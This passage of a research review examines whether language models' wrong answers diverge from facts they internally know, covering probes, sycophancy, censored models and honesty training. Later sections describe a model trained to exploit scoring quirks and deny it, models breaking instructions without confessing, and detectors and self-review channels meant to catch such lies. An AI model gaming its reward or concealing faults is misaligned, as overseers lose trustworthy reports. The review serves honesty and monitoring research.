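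Sceptics regard a probe as a second predictor with errors of its own, so when it disagrees with the model's answer, one of the two will often be right by luck. People choose the probe's labels, and it may succeed by learning the task from them without revealing what the model represents. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns of this. It also summarises earlier work in which a model could encode the right answer while giving a wrong one, but the signals of truthfulness generalised poorly across datasets.

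The evidence supports each view for different kinds of question. The case for latent knowledge is strong for plain factual recall, because probes have worked on new people and new relations when wording gave little help. For misconceptions and sycophantic agreement, where a reliable probe would be most useful, the sceptical view is the safer default unless researchers have tested the probe on labelled examples of the same kind.

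### Controls that can settle a case

The first control is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. In *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images, probes trained on random labels averaged 48 to 49 percent accuracy, while probes trained to detect whether the model had received the image reached at least 99 percent. The high score therefore didn't come from the probe being flexible enough to fit any set of labels. But the probe could still be relying on surface cues, because randomizing the labels also breaks the link between those cues and the labels.

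The test questions should also involve people and things that don't appear in the probe's training data. Otherwise the probe may learn that a model tends to be wrong about a certain person. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that models tie some keywords, such as an award, more closely to one person than to another who also fits, and that these ties influence their answers. Models may therefore repeatedly make errors about the same people. Near-copies of training examples in the test data can also make a probe look worse than it is. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe's accuracy was 24.4 percent when two versions of the same example, with opposite labels, could be split between the training and test data, and 56 percent when they were kept together.

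A text-only baseline, which shows how much wording alone predicts, is most informative on queries with misleading cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test whether probes could detect what kind of capability a query requires. The probes reached 79 percent accuracy, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text-only methods, so the probes must have used information that those methods did not capture from the wording.

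Researchers can also change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this just before the word that makes a statement true, and compared the effect on that word with the effect on a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for their probe, 0.411 for the two-direction probe from *Truth is Universal* and 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between averages. But the two-direction probe was among those that transferred poorly, so a causal effect doesn't guarantee that a probe will work elsewhere.

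Ying and colleagues ran a similar test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1,024 factual questions. Intervening along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while intervening along the general direction slightly reduced it. Neither had much effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, and the intervention has to work on those questions to show that a model's answers diverge from what it knows.

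The baseline also has to come from the questions the model got wrong, because a probe's overall accuracy may depend mostly on questions the model answers correctly. Suppose a probe always succeeds when the model has latent knowledge and otherwise does only as well as a text-only classifier. Then

share with latent knowledge = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

If a model gets 200 two-way questions wrong, the probe might pick the right answer on 150 of them (75 percent) and the text-only classifier on 124 (62 percent). The share of questions with latent knowledge is then the gap between the two accuracies divided by the classifier's error rate, 0.13/0.38, or about 34 percent. That is roughly 68 cases, not 150. Without such a baseline for the same kind of question, a wrong answer where the probe is right is a reason to test the model's knowledge in another way,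 but shouldn't count as divergence by itself.

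## How the question features compare and combine

Finding out which features matter most requires one large set of questions labelled for every feature, because experiments on single features each use different questions, models and tests of latent knowledge. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) assembled 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets and related 17 features of each query to how often GPT-4o answered it wrongly.

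### Labelling the questions

GPT-4o labelled most of the features. For each one, it received a definition, a few criteria and five examples, and output true or false with a short reason. A query lacks specificity if it leaves out details needed to choose between readings, as in "Tell me about Tesla". It has an unresolved reference if a word such as "he" or "that paper" points to something the query doesn't identify. It is answerable if it has a verifiable answer based on the supplied context or widely known facts, which rules out "Will Stock X crash next month?"

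To measure risk, Watson and colleagues had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each query. A language-model judge's verdict made up 60 percent of each answer's score, and similarity to the reference answer made up the rest. They called a query safe if no answers were wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

They then fitted a proportional-odds model. It gives each query a risk score, η, by adding a fixed amount for every feature present, and uses two cut-offs to divide the scale into safe, borderline and risky:

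log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = τₖ − η

η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + dataset effect + format effect

Y is 0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for risky, and τ₀ and τ₁ are the cut-offs. Each x is 1 if the query has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. By assumption, a feature multiplies the odds of a worse category by the same factor, e^β, at both cut-offs. For lack of specificity, β is 0.868, so the factor is 2.38. If a specific query had a 20 percent chance of being risky, an otherwise identical vague one would have a 37 percent chance.

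These are some of the results from a version without the dataset and format effects:

| Feature | Coefficient (β) | Odds ratio (e^β) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 0.868 | 2.38 |
| Several subordinate clauses | 0.568 | 1.76 |
| Negation | 0.311 | 1.36 |
| Unresolved reference | 0.214 | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Presupposition | 0.056 | 1.06 |
| Specialised subject | 0.003 | 1.00 |
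| Clear purpose | −0.168 | 0.85 |
| Answerable | −1.106 | 0.33 |

Answerability is associated with the lowest risk and vagueness with the highest. The small coefficients are consistent with the experiments on single features, because the labels cover different things from those experiments. The "rare words" label covers technical terms such as "syzygy", not obscure people. About 87 percent of the queries contain a presupposition, and most of those are presumably true, so the presupposition label is a poor measure of false premises. No label covers reversed facts, popular misconceptions or a user's opinion.

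### Dataset and task format

GPT-4o had to answer open questions without a passage or a list of options, and 44.5 percent of them were risky, compared with 23.1 percent of multiple-choice questions and 8.0 percent of questions with a passage that contained the answer. Any feature that is more common in open questions will therefore seem to raise risk, even if it has no effect.

Longer queries had lower risk overall, but among open questions risk rose with length, so the overall trend can be misleading. The likely reason for the difference is that length includes any supplied passage, so the longest queries tend to be the ones where GPT-4o could look up the answer.

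Question format can affect a model's score even when the questions come from the same dataset. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports that GPT-4o scored 81 percent on TruthfulQA with answer options and 50 percent without them. On the science questions in SciQ, it scored 78 percent with options and 71 percent without. Some of the difference comes from guessing, and some from the model recognising an answer it wouldn't have produced by itself.

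To deal with this, Watson and colleagues added the dataset and format effects to the model and refitted it with each dataset left out in turn. The largest coefficients kept their signs. They also compared queries that had a feature with similar queries that lacked it. In these comparisons, vagueness raised the share of risky queries by 20 to 21 percentage points, complex clauses by 8 to 10, and unresolved references by 6 to 7. Rare words and presuppositions added less than 2 points.

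Negation and answerability had too few comparable queries for such an estimate, because only 4 percent of the queries contained a negation and 93 percent were answerable. The coefficients for these two features are therefore only correlations, and Watson and colleagues don't claim that any of the features causes errors. Even the result for vagueness may partly reflect how the answers were marked, since a vague question can have several reasonable answers but the dataset accepts only one.

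### Predicting errors is not predicting divergence

The regression predicts errors, whether they come from ignorance or from divergence. A feature can change the balance between the two without changing their total, or change the total through ignorance alone. The numbers in this table are invented (wrong answers per 100 questions):

| Type of question | Wrong, no latent knowledge | Wrong, latent knowledge | All errors |
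|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Questions about events after training | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Questions about well-known myths | 2 | 18 | 20 |

A regression on errors would give recent events a large positive coefficient, even though they add no divergence. Myths nearly double divergence but would get a coefficient of zero. Someone who used the regression to decide where to look for latent knowledge would therefore choose questions about recent events over questions about myths.

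Watson and colleagues' outcome includes a rough test of latent knowledge. On a borderline query, GPT-4o answered at least half of the paraphrases correctly, so its wrong answers to the others may be divergence. About 24 percent of all queries were borderline. Guessing accounts for some of them, since a model choosing at random among four options would get a borderline result about 17 percent of the time. But 22 percent of the open questions were also borderline, and guesses are rarely correct on those. The regression treats "borderline" only as a midpoint between safe and risky. Predicting it separately, for open questions alone, would come closer to showing which features are associated with divergence.

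### Facts and mathematics

A specialised subject made almost no difference to GPT-4o's risk of error, but subject area may affect whether a model's hidden states carry information about its own success. Ashuach and colleagues provide some evidence for this by comparing probes on a model's own states with probes on other models' states.

On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 percent. That figure isn't a difference in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states covered:

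share covered = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

In a run that included a 32-billion-parameter model among the outside models, Gemma-2-9B's lead on trivia questions was 0.034, or 6.8 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The lead was statistically significant but far too small to identify individual errors. It may also be slightly inflated, because an outside probe that partly detects the outside model's own success will be less accurate on these questions.

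There was no consistent advantage for mathematics. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on competition problems, and the outside probes often did better on school word problems, though no pair of models differed on more than 216 of those. The advantage on factual questions appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew with depth, which fits the idea that each model recalls a somewhat different set of facts. The difficulty of a maths problem seems to depend more on the problem itself.

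Much of what the probes detected was the models' familiarity with the topic. When the models received only the names and nouns from a factual question, the probes kept 54 to 75 percent of their advantage over guessing. These results don't show that divergence is more common for facts than for mathematics, because a probe can predict that a model will fail even when the model doesn't know the right answer.

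### Why features can add up to a changed answer

The query regression can't show whether features reinforce each other, because Watson and colleagues didn't model interactions. It multiplies the odds ratios of the individual features, so a question that is both vague and negated gets a factor of 2.38 × 1.36, or about 3.2, even if the real combined effect is different.

Question features are likely to interact in their effects on the answers themselves. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) point out in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* that a user's push changes a correct answer only if it exceeds the gap between the right and wrong answers without pressure.

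Obscurity and a user's opinion can together cause an error that neither causes alone. Suppose the gap is 3 for a well-known fact and 1 for an obscure one, and the model answers both correctly when the user gives no opinion. An opinion that reduces each gap by 2 changes only the answer about the obscure fact.

De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one right and one wrong option. They kept only cases where the model preferred the right option and had produced the right answer in at least one of 20 free attempts (the median was 19). When a user suggested the wrong answer but was "very unsure" about it, the models changed 17 percent of their choices. They changed 47 percent when the user was "very sure" and 55 percent when an expert endorsed the wrong answer. Telling the models only who the user was, without suggesting an answer, changed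 fewer than 1 percent.

### Uncertain answers under pressure

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty before applying any pressure. They asked seven models medical, economics and business questions with ten options, 100 times each (50 for GPT-5.4), and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts that chose option a. H is 0 if every attempt gave the same answer and 1 if two options each got half. The researchers then asked each question again with four options, and after the model had chosen, proposed a fifth, wrong one. The models switched to it at these rates (average over the seven models, in percent):

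| Questions | Same answer every time (H = 0) | Varying answers (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 |

Uncertain answers were easier to change on all four sets, but the effect varied greatly between models. For GPT-5.4 it ranged from 1.4 points on diagnosis to 16.5 on economics, and for Olmo 3.1 it was close to zero on two sets. The largest increase, from 7 to 77 percent for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, is less reliable because few questions were in the uncertain group. The model's overall rate of 9.9 percent implies that the group contained only about 4 percent of the questions, or roughly 35.

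The effect of the kind of pressure also depended on the model's uncertainty. On the economics questions, attributing the suggestion to senior economists made GPT-5.4 more likely to switch, but mainly when it was uncertain. The attribution made Mistral and Qwen 2.5 more likely to switch even when their answers were consistent.

These figures don't measure divergence, because Guo and colleagues deliberately didn't check whether the first answer was correct. An uncertain model is wrong more often, and if it swaps one wrong guess for another, it hasn't departed from anything it knew. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that, among correct answers, those given with low confidence were the most likely to change, at 9.3 percent. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that started with low stated confidence often lost nearly all of it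 within two rounds of persuasion, while high confidence declined gradually. Huang and Zhang found a similar result with moral dilemmas, though these had no right answers.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge from ignorance most clearly. It tested eight current models with reasoning switched off, in conversations where a user pushed a fixed answer for three turns. Some questions were logic puzzles in which refuting the user's answer required combining between 4 and 16 clues. A puzzle counted as solvable for a model if the model answered it correctly at least 80 percent of the time before any pressure, and as unsolvable if the model did so at most 20 percent of the time.

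When these hard puzzles were unsolvable, the models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 35.5 percent of conversations, compared with 3.5 percent when the puzzles were solvable. Most of the sycophancy on hard puzzles therefore came from models that hadn't found the right answer, so it wasn't divergence. With maximum reasoning, the two models that Yang and colleagues retested never gave in on these puzzles.

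They also fitted a regression that does include interactions between the type of question, the model and the style of pressure. Its fit was 0.523, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over predicting a constant rate. Removing the type of question and its interactions lowered the fit by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the model and 0.009 for the style of pressure. Much of the 0.485 drop is due to the choice of questions, which ranged from basic facts, where models gave in 1.3 percent of the time, to personal choices, where endorsing the user's preference isn't an error and models did so 77 percent of the time.

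The 1.3 percent is hard to compare with De Marez and colleagues' 55 percent for expert claims. Their models were smaller, many had no post-training, and all had to choose between two options, whereas Yang's models wrote free replies to questions about common facts.

### The missing test for rare facts

Models probably change their answers under pressure more readily when a fact is rare, because they recall rare facts less reliably, but none of these experiments measured this directly by varying rarity while keeping the pressure the same. Uncertainty is an imperfect substitute for rarity, since a model can be consistent about an obscure fact and waver on a famous one.

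*Knowledge After Collapse* provides most of the design for a study comparing question features. It keeps a question only if the model answers two wordings of it correctly, then pushes the model toward one specific wrong answer over four turns. Its questions include 500 from PopQA, which records how popular each entity is, but its main results compare models and kinds of pressure. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 all knew, the largest model adopted the false answer 45 points less often than the smallest.

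A test of rarity would start with the same filter and compare the share of correct answers that models abandon about rare and popular entities. Counting appearances in public training data, as Ye and colleagues did for OLMo 2, would measure rarity better than page views. The test should word the pressure in several ways, because 12 alternative scripts in *Knowledge After Collapse* lowered the rate of false answers by an average of 13 to 29 points, depending on the model. Researchers should also check the questions first, since only 43 percent of the PopQA items passed that study's audit.

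The filter removes more rare facts than popular ones and leaves the rare facts the model knows best, so a simple comparison would underestimate the effect of rarity. Recording how strongly the model prefers the right answer before the pressure starts would help. If the model abandoned right answers about rare facts more often overall, but not when compared with popular facts for which its initial preference was equally strong, weak preference would explain the difference. If a difference remained, rarity would also be making the model more responsive to the user.

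## Getting answers that match what the model knows

A model's answer can diverge from what it knows because it failed to recall the fact, because something in the prompt led it to a different answer, or because training suppressed the answer. A remedy for one cause may not work for another. Thinking before answering helps models recall obscure facts, but Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that it made no significant difference to the honesty of models trained to avoid politically sensitive facts.

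### Why thinking helps with recall

In models trained for it, thinking recovers about half of the facts they have stored but can't recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason. They took three models that can answer with or without thinking (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) and asked them 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

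pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, it has a 10 percent chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, that rises to 87 percent. Pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, therefore shows whether a model can produce the answer at all when k is large. Thinking before answering raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. The few questions that required several steps gained no more than the simple ones, so thinking seems to help mostly by improving recall.

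Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell.

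The other part comes from recalling related facts, which the researchers call factual priming. They extracted the facts mentioned in the model's thinking, removed any statement that linked an answer to the question, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, the model without thinking named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings. Some lists may have given too much away, because the filter kept statements that named the right answer without linking it to the question.

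Extra computation may matter more than facts when the model has only one attempt. Ordinary thinking reached 27.9 and 56.9 percent accuracy on the two sets, and meaningless filler produced roughly 77 and 87 percent of the improvement that thinking did.

Thinking can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the model's thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of the final answers were right when all the facts were correct, compared with 32.2 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found a slope of about 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect. This is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because some of the rates came from as few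 as ten attempts, and random error in them would lower the slope even if false facts had no effect.

Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. But a checker with web search could usually look up the answer itself, so this filtering is more useful as a training signal than as a way to answer questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also supports training, reporting that by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

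### Removing the pressure

If a user's opinion or a leading question caused the error, the simplest remedy is to ask a neutral question in a new conversation. For facts the model knows, this works almost by definition, because most studies determine what a model knows by asking it a neutral question. The conversation has to be new because earlier exchanges can also cause errors. After its long conversation about chakras, Gemma gave wrong answers even to plainly worded questions.

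Within the original conversation, telling the model to correct unsupported assumptions can help, as it did with the teachers' questions about learning styles. Newer post-training can also greatly reduce sycophantic agreement. Having the model think before it answers is less reliable, because thinking can lead it towards the user's answer as well as away from it.

Some remedies also make a model ignore valid corrections, as switching off the weights that support agreement did. Whether such a remedy is worthwhile depends on how often users are right:

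change in accuracy = p × x − q × y

Suppose a remedy makes a model 30 percentage points less likely to give up a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one, but also 40 points less likely to accept a right correction. If the model starts out right and the user suggests a wrong answer in 20 percent of conversations, and the model starts out wrong and the user suggests the right answer in 10 percent, accuracy rises by 2 points. If those shares are reversed, as they might be when the users are specialists, accuracy falls by 5 points. A test that includes only wrong suggestions measures the gain but not the loss, so it will always favour a model that changes its answers less often.

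### Facts that training suppresses

Casademunt and colleagues studied models from Chinese developers that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They tested their two main models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 90 questions that tended to produce false answers, and compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. The Qwen models sometimes gave the correct facts in reply to an ordinary question, which is evidence that they had stored those facts.

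The three methods that worked best were having the model continue a plain document instead of replying in its usual chat format, putting 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and training the model further on honest answers about other subjects. After the further training, the smaller model supplied 73 percent of the facts over ten attempts, up from 26 percent. None of the added material concerned the sensitive topics, so the model must already have had the facts.

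These methods may have weakened a habit of avoidance more than they encouraged honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat messages also helped, as did further training on ordinary instructions and replies. The two prompt-based methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method removed all the false answers.

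The models also identified their own falsehoods well when the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, almost matching the uncensored model's accuracy. Asking a model directly whether its last reply was inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-32B did fairly well but raised more false alarms, while the smaller model reported errors more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

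Anthropic ran a broader comparison in 2025, using 32 models set up to be dishonest in various ways. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 percent, and adding honesty prompts brought it to 65 percent. The better methods for detecting lies had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. Training a separate output channel reserved for honest statements did no better than making the assistant more honest in general.

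### Training a model to report on itself

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a separate channel. The method adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a model. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer. The software then switches it on and inserts an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". Since the adapter can't affect the answer, developers can make the reviewer as cautious as they like.

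To create training examples, Dietz and colleagues had models do each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both sets of instructions and wrote the reviews. Someone who saw only the answer wouldn't know the instructions, so a reviewer trained on these examples should learn to draw on the model's internal states.

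The main test used a Llama-3.3-70B model that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were scored, and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Half of the answers under review exploited a quirk and half were clean (results in percent):

| Reviewer | Faulty answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
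| The same model, no adapter | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| The same model with the adapter | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |

A version trained without any examples of gaming a score also averaged 96.0 percent. The ordinary Llama model had no training as a reviewer, so some of the 24-point lead over it may come from that training rather than from access to the model's knowledge. The text of the reviews is better evidence, because many named the invented quirks, which appeared nowhere in the reviewer's training data.

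The method also worked on other kinds of fault. On topics left out of training, a Qwen3-14B reviewer was right 90.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for a linear probe. But reviewers were very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, this training would help when a model knowingly distorts an answer, but not with most recall failures.

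*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer when a system message requests one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and scores the answer separately, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's reward. In one case, the model had to write sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but didn't get the counts right, then admitted in the confession that it had failed.

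In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking, after being trained to confess, broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just the faulty ones. If the model broke instructions in 20 percent of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 percent of those cases. It also confessed fairly well before the training, so the 4.4 percent doesn't show how much the training added.

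OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was mostly because of genuine confusion, for example because they hadn't noticed their mistake. A confession can therefore reveal a failure the model noticed, such as a missing file that it didn't mention in its report, but not one it overlooked. Confessing also doesn't correct the original answer.

Detectors trained to classify statements as lies work less well on unfamiliar kinds of lie. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that such detectors had an AUROC of about 0.95 on familiar kinds but 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, only slightly better than prompting a model to judge the statement.

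### Correct signals and uncorrected answers

If a probe can read the right answer from a model's hidden states, shifting those states along the probe's direction might correct the output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Even if the probe ranked every flagged hazard above every harmless message, its AUROC on the missed hazards would still be 0.967, so the hidden states distinguished those from harmless messages too.

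Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, but they got the figure by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. The detection rate was also too low because their keyword search of the replies missed some valid warnings. A better search raised it to 73 percent.

The probe's score may also be inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that detected only a message's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

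The researchers tried four ways to correct the answers. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts, and the others on Qwen. The table gives the best result for each:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing concepts linked to hazards | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising internal features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
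| Pushing the hidden state at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing the hidden state at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts corrected 26 of the 85 missed hazards and lost 29 detections, so the choice of concepts made no clear difference. The last two methods pushed the state from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. The push at layer 23 beat a random push only at higher strength, and it never corrected more than a quarter of the errors. Even that result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. A fuller test would also count false alarms, because the push could make the model flag harmless messages.

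Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, had even less success with trivia questions. They trained probes to detect wrong answers in seven older or smaller models, then pushed hidden states along the probes' directions. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any answers. But they didn't test whether the models knew the answers. The smallest model answered only 13 percent of the questions correctly, and a general direction for "correct" can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Steering did somewhat better in Simhi and colleagues' tests, which used facts the models had shown they knew.

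The best direction for detecting a problem may be a poor one for fixing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares the direction that detects fabrication with the direction that controls the answer, in four models that fabricate answers when they should decline. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.20. Pushing along the detection direction made the fabrication worse. Turning it by 15 degrees towards the control direction raised the refusal rate from 13 to 60 percent in one test.

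For now, probes are more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for correcting them. Basu and colleagues suggest having a person review flagged cases. Roy and colleagues found that the model's own output confidence usually detected errors better than their probes did, but the probes could raise a warning before the model had written anything. Both methods need testing on the type of question people will use them for.

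### One question asked five ways

A user who has no access to hidden states can still learn something by varying the question. Suppose the question is "In which city did the composer Edda Marlow die?" Both Marlow and the results below are invented, and the right answer is Lisbon. The user also asks the question in different words, then with "I think it was Madrid" added, then with a choice of four cities that includes Lisbon, Madrid and Rome, and finally in its original form with thinking switched on. Each version gets ten attempts, all in new conversations. These are five possible patterns, showing the most common answer to each version:

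| Neutral | Reworded | Wrong opinion | Multiple choice | Thinking | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Lisbon | Madrid | Lisbon | Lisbon | Sycophantic agreement |
| Rome | Rome | Madrid | Lisbon | Lisbon | Recall failure |
| Rome | Lisbon | Madrid | Lisbon | Lisbon | Recall that depends on wording |
| Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon | Rome | Thinking that introduces an error |
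| Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Ignorance, a misconception or suppression |

In the first pattern, the model answers wrongly only because of the opinion, so its answer clearly diverges from what it knows. It is unclear whether the model goes along with anyone's opinion or just gives too much weight to users' opinions. The user could test this by suggesting the right city on questions the model gets wrong. If the model rejects those suggestions too, an instruction to resist pressure would probably make it worse.

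The second pattern suggests that the model has stored the fact but can't recall it directly. But it may have guessed Lisbon from the four options because Marlow wrote songs in Portuguese, and thinking could have led to the same guess. Shuffling the options would rule out a preference for one position, but not this kind of guess. A stronger test would give the model the original text of a biography up to the name of the city. The switch from Rome to Madrid isn't sycophantic agreement, because the model hadn't given a correct answer to abandon.

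The third pattern could be chance if the model says "Rome" six times out of ten in one wording and "Lisbon" six times out of ten in the other. Nine out of ten in each would be much harder to explain by chance. In the fourth pattern, the user can check the thinking for a false fact that leads to Rome, such as a claim that Marlow spent her last years in Italy.

All these interpretations rely on knowing that Lisbon is right. Without that knowledge, the second pattern is two votes for Rome, two for Lisbon and one for Madrid, so a majority vote among the five versions wouldn't settle it. Choosing Lisbon because it came from thinking would be a judgement about which version to trust.

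### When every answer agrees

One objection to all such tests is that a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as in the last pattern. Ren and colleagues therefore score honesty and accuracy separately in MASK, where a model that always says "Rome" would count as honest but mistaken.

This works only if the model answers the neutral question with what it believes. The models trained to avoid sensitive topics often answer even a plain question falsely, and the benchmark could record that falsehood as the model's belief. A model's answers can then be consistent with each other but still differ from what it knows.

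A model may also repeat a falsehood consistently because it has come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examine models that researchers trained to lie. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still represent it as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. In most of seven families of such models, *Did you lie?* found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting. This makes earlier results on detecting lies hard to interpret, because some of the "lies" may have been ordinary errors. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to verify that each model believed the opposite of what it said.

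In Edda Marlow's case, a developer could try the methods that worked on suppressed facts, such as further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects. If the model then consistently said "Lisbon", it had probably already stored the city, since nothing in the training mentioned her. If it still said "Rome", it would be more likely that the model didn't know the city, but the method might also have failed to overcome the suppression.
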